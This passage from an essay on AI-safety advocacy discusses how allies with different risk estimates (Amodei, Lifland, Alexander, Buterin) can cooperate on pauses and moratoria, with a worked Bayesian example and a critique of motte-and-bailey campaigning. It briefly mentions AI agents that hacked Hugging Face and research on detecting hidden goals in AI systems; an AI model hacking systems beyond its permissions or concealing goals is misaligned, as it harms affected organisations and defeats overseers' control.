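Dario Amodei signed the July letter and called for a slowdown himself in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, and because a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly as the ones that hacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. But he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

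Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers had no good use for the time. Studying the risks of advanced AI on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

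Amodei puts the risk at 10 to 25 percent, so he accepts something close to the first premise of the ten percent argument, but he rejects a general pause. He disputes that a halt would lower the risk by enough to justify what would be lost. He also objects to treating the risk as a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the right choices can make it very small. He may be wrong, and a halt would damage the company he runs, but advocates cannot answer these objections by repeating the number.

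Amodei's position also shows how a campaign can make its demand look more moderate by citing someone with a moderate estimate. MIRI's treaty proposal cites his estimate in support of a worldwide halt. The citation is fair evidence that a well-informed person sees a serious danger, but a reader could easily assume that he also supports the halt. Adding "although he opposes a pause" would prevent the mistake.

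The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Daniel Kokotajlo works, supports several of Amodei's proposals but wants to go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, backs mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also likes Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to improve the next one. The group estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

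Amodei and Lifland could lobby for the waiting period together. If it became law, they would immediately disagree about what should come next, but neither could accuse the other of having hidden the disagreement.

### When the evidence changes

Suppose Ruth and Sam win their moratorium, and two years later researchers find a much better way to detect hidden goals in an AI system. Ruth and Sam both judge that this discovery was five times as likely if AI can be developed safely as if development would end in catastrophe. Each should therefore divide their odds of catastrophe by five.

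| | Sam | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the discovery | 1 to 9 | 19 to 1 |
| Probability before | 10% | 95% |
| Odds after the discovery | 1 to 45 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Probability after | About 2% | About 79% |

Sam is now below the 6 percent threshold. By his estimate, continuing the moratorium would lose 3 percent of what is at stake and save only about 1 percent, so he wants to end it. Ruth is still far above the threshold and wants the moratorium to continue. They gave the same evidence the same weight, so neither is being stubborn. It would take four independent discoveries of this strength to bring Ruth below 6 percent.

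She might not count the discovery as evidence. If she is as sceptical of the new method as Soares is of good behaviour in training, she will stay at 95 percent.

Bad news brings the allies' estimates closer together. Evidence that multiplied their odds by five would move Sam from 10 to 36 percent and Ruth from 95 to 99. Sam might then consider much stronger measures. The Hugging Face hack seems to have affected Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in this way. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that the world might have to pace AI development.

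#### Whether Sam was misled

If Ruth let Sam believe that her estimate was about ten percent, she misled him. He would have expected her to want the moratorium to end at about the same time he did. He also has a stronger complaint than someone who heard her on the radio, because he gave the campaign his time and name.

If Ruth told Sam "95 percent" but never said what would change her mind, she did not deceive him. He could have worked out that she would be slower to leave, but not whether she would treat a discovery like this one as good news, so she should have told him. Sam owed her the same openness, because she may have built a campaign around an ally who was always likely to leave after one encouraging result.

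Sam's bigger problem is that leaving the alliance does not end the moratorium. If the law has no expiry date, he may be unable to undo what he helped create. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, considers this kind of worry overblown. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that stopping AI too much would do tiny harm compared with stopping it too little, and that society is unlikely to forget about such a useful technology forever. That should reassure someone who thinks the danger is large, but it is less persuasive for Sam, who now thinks the moratorium does more harm than good.

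### When the first choice fails

Allies can want the same thing and still disagree about what to do if they don't get it. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". The strategy is for safety-minded companies to stop building advanced AI even if their rivals carry on, and for their employees to quit. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

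Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's objection to unilateral stopping in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so he wants careful companies to stay in the race and use any lead to work on safety. He thinks unilateral stopping makes sense only if one accepts further claims, such as that alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause. Mowshowitz replies that warnings and resignations can help with both plans, and that the case for stopping doesn't depend only on the claims Alexander lists.

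How much someone has to lose by abandoning the fallback plan depends heavily on their p(doom). Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive, and that reckless companies could ruin its good odds. Someone who puts the risk at 95 percent has much less to lose. The two can campaign together for a treaty for years before this difference matters.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback plan itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases a group that considers itself the good side hurries to build dangerous AI first. He thinks people in the Bay Area AI scene have moved from seeking large coalitions to trusting small ones. If he is right, arguments that appeal to people with different estimates of the risk have become less common just as governments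 have started to listen.

### Which message attracts more allies

In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alexander described a disagreement about persuasion. Incrementalists favour modest measures and moderate language, while MIRI favours saying bluntly that superintelligence would kill everyone. Each side believes its own message will persuade more people.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" is good evidence for the incrementalists if the aim is to collect signatures. Mowshowitz thinks it is about as explicit as it could be without losing important supporters. Kokotajlo, who is far more worried than many of the signatories, became more hopeful after seeing it. But signatures matter little if they don't change policy. One reader of Mowshowitz's post compared the letter to the physicists' campaign against nuclear weapons, which had little influence even though physicists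 had built the weapons. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said policymakers know they can't judge which issues matter, so credible public signals help them justify acting.

Incrementalists can also use a modest agreement as the start of a longer argument. Mowshowitz suggests first persuading people that security measures are necessary, then showing them later that they are not enough. This is honest if campaigners argue separately for the later step, but it becomes a motte-and-bailey if they treat support for security measures as support for a halt.

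#### The defence of mild motte-and-bailey

The LessWrong commenter who recommended "mild" motte-and-bailey on television compared a broad coalition to a battering ram against extinction risk. The commenter thought campaigners shouldn't use up the audience's attention explaining that some of the popular figures they name don't expect extinction, and argued that in such an unusual situation campaigners should judge each action by its likely effects rather than by ordinary rules of good debate.

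This defence has some force, since nobody can list every disagreement in a television interview. But an advocate can say "They don't all agree about why" in a few seconds. Leaving it out gives viewers a false reason to believe the warning, because they will count Prince Harry and Steve Bannon as two more people who expect extinction.

The tactic also endangers the alliance it is meant to serve. Public figures may leave if they discover that a campaign has attached their names to a claim they reject, and others may refuse to sign the next statement. Policymakers would then have less reason to treat a long list of names as a credible signal. Even if the tactic helps win a moratorium, keeping it in place would take years of support.

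### What allies can disclose in advance

Allies can avoid most of these problems by telling each other and the public three things before they start. The first is how likely each of them thinks catastrophe is. The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" show that a campaign can publish differences on this question and still keep its broad support. Signatories don't need to give a number if they say roughly how worried they are.

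Allies should also say which measure they agree on and which larger measures some of them want. Ruth can write that she hopes the moratorium will lead to a permanent ban, and Sam can write that he would oppose one. That makes it harder for anyone to present Sam's signature as support for Ruth's next demand.

The hardest thing to settle is when the measure should end. Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), recommends a pause in which a company stops training on its own but resumes if this does not lead others to stop. Lifland would hold back dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, but would resume slowly if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

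Ruth and Sam may never agree on what counts as "safe". Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people who disagree about an abstraction can often agree on something more specific. Ruth and Sam could both support a three-year moratorium that lapses unless the legislature renews it, because agreeing on an expiry date does not require a shared theory of alignment. Ruth would risk the moratorium lapsing while she still puts the chance of extinction at 79 percent, but without Sam's support she might not get one at all.
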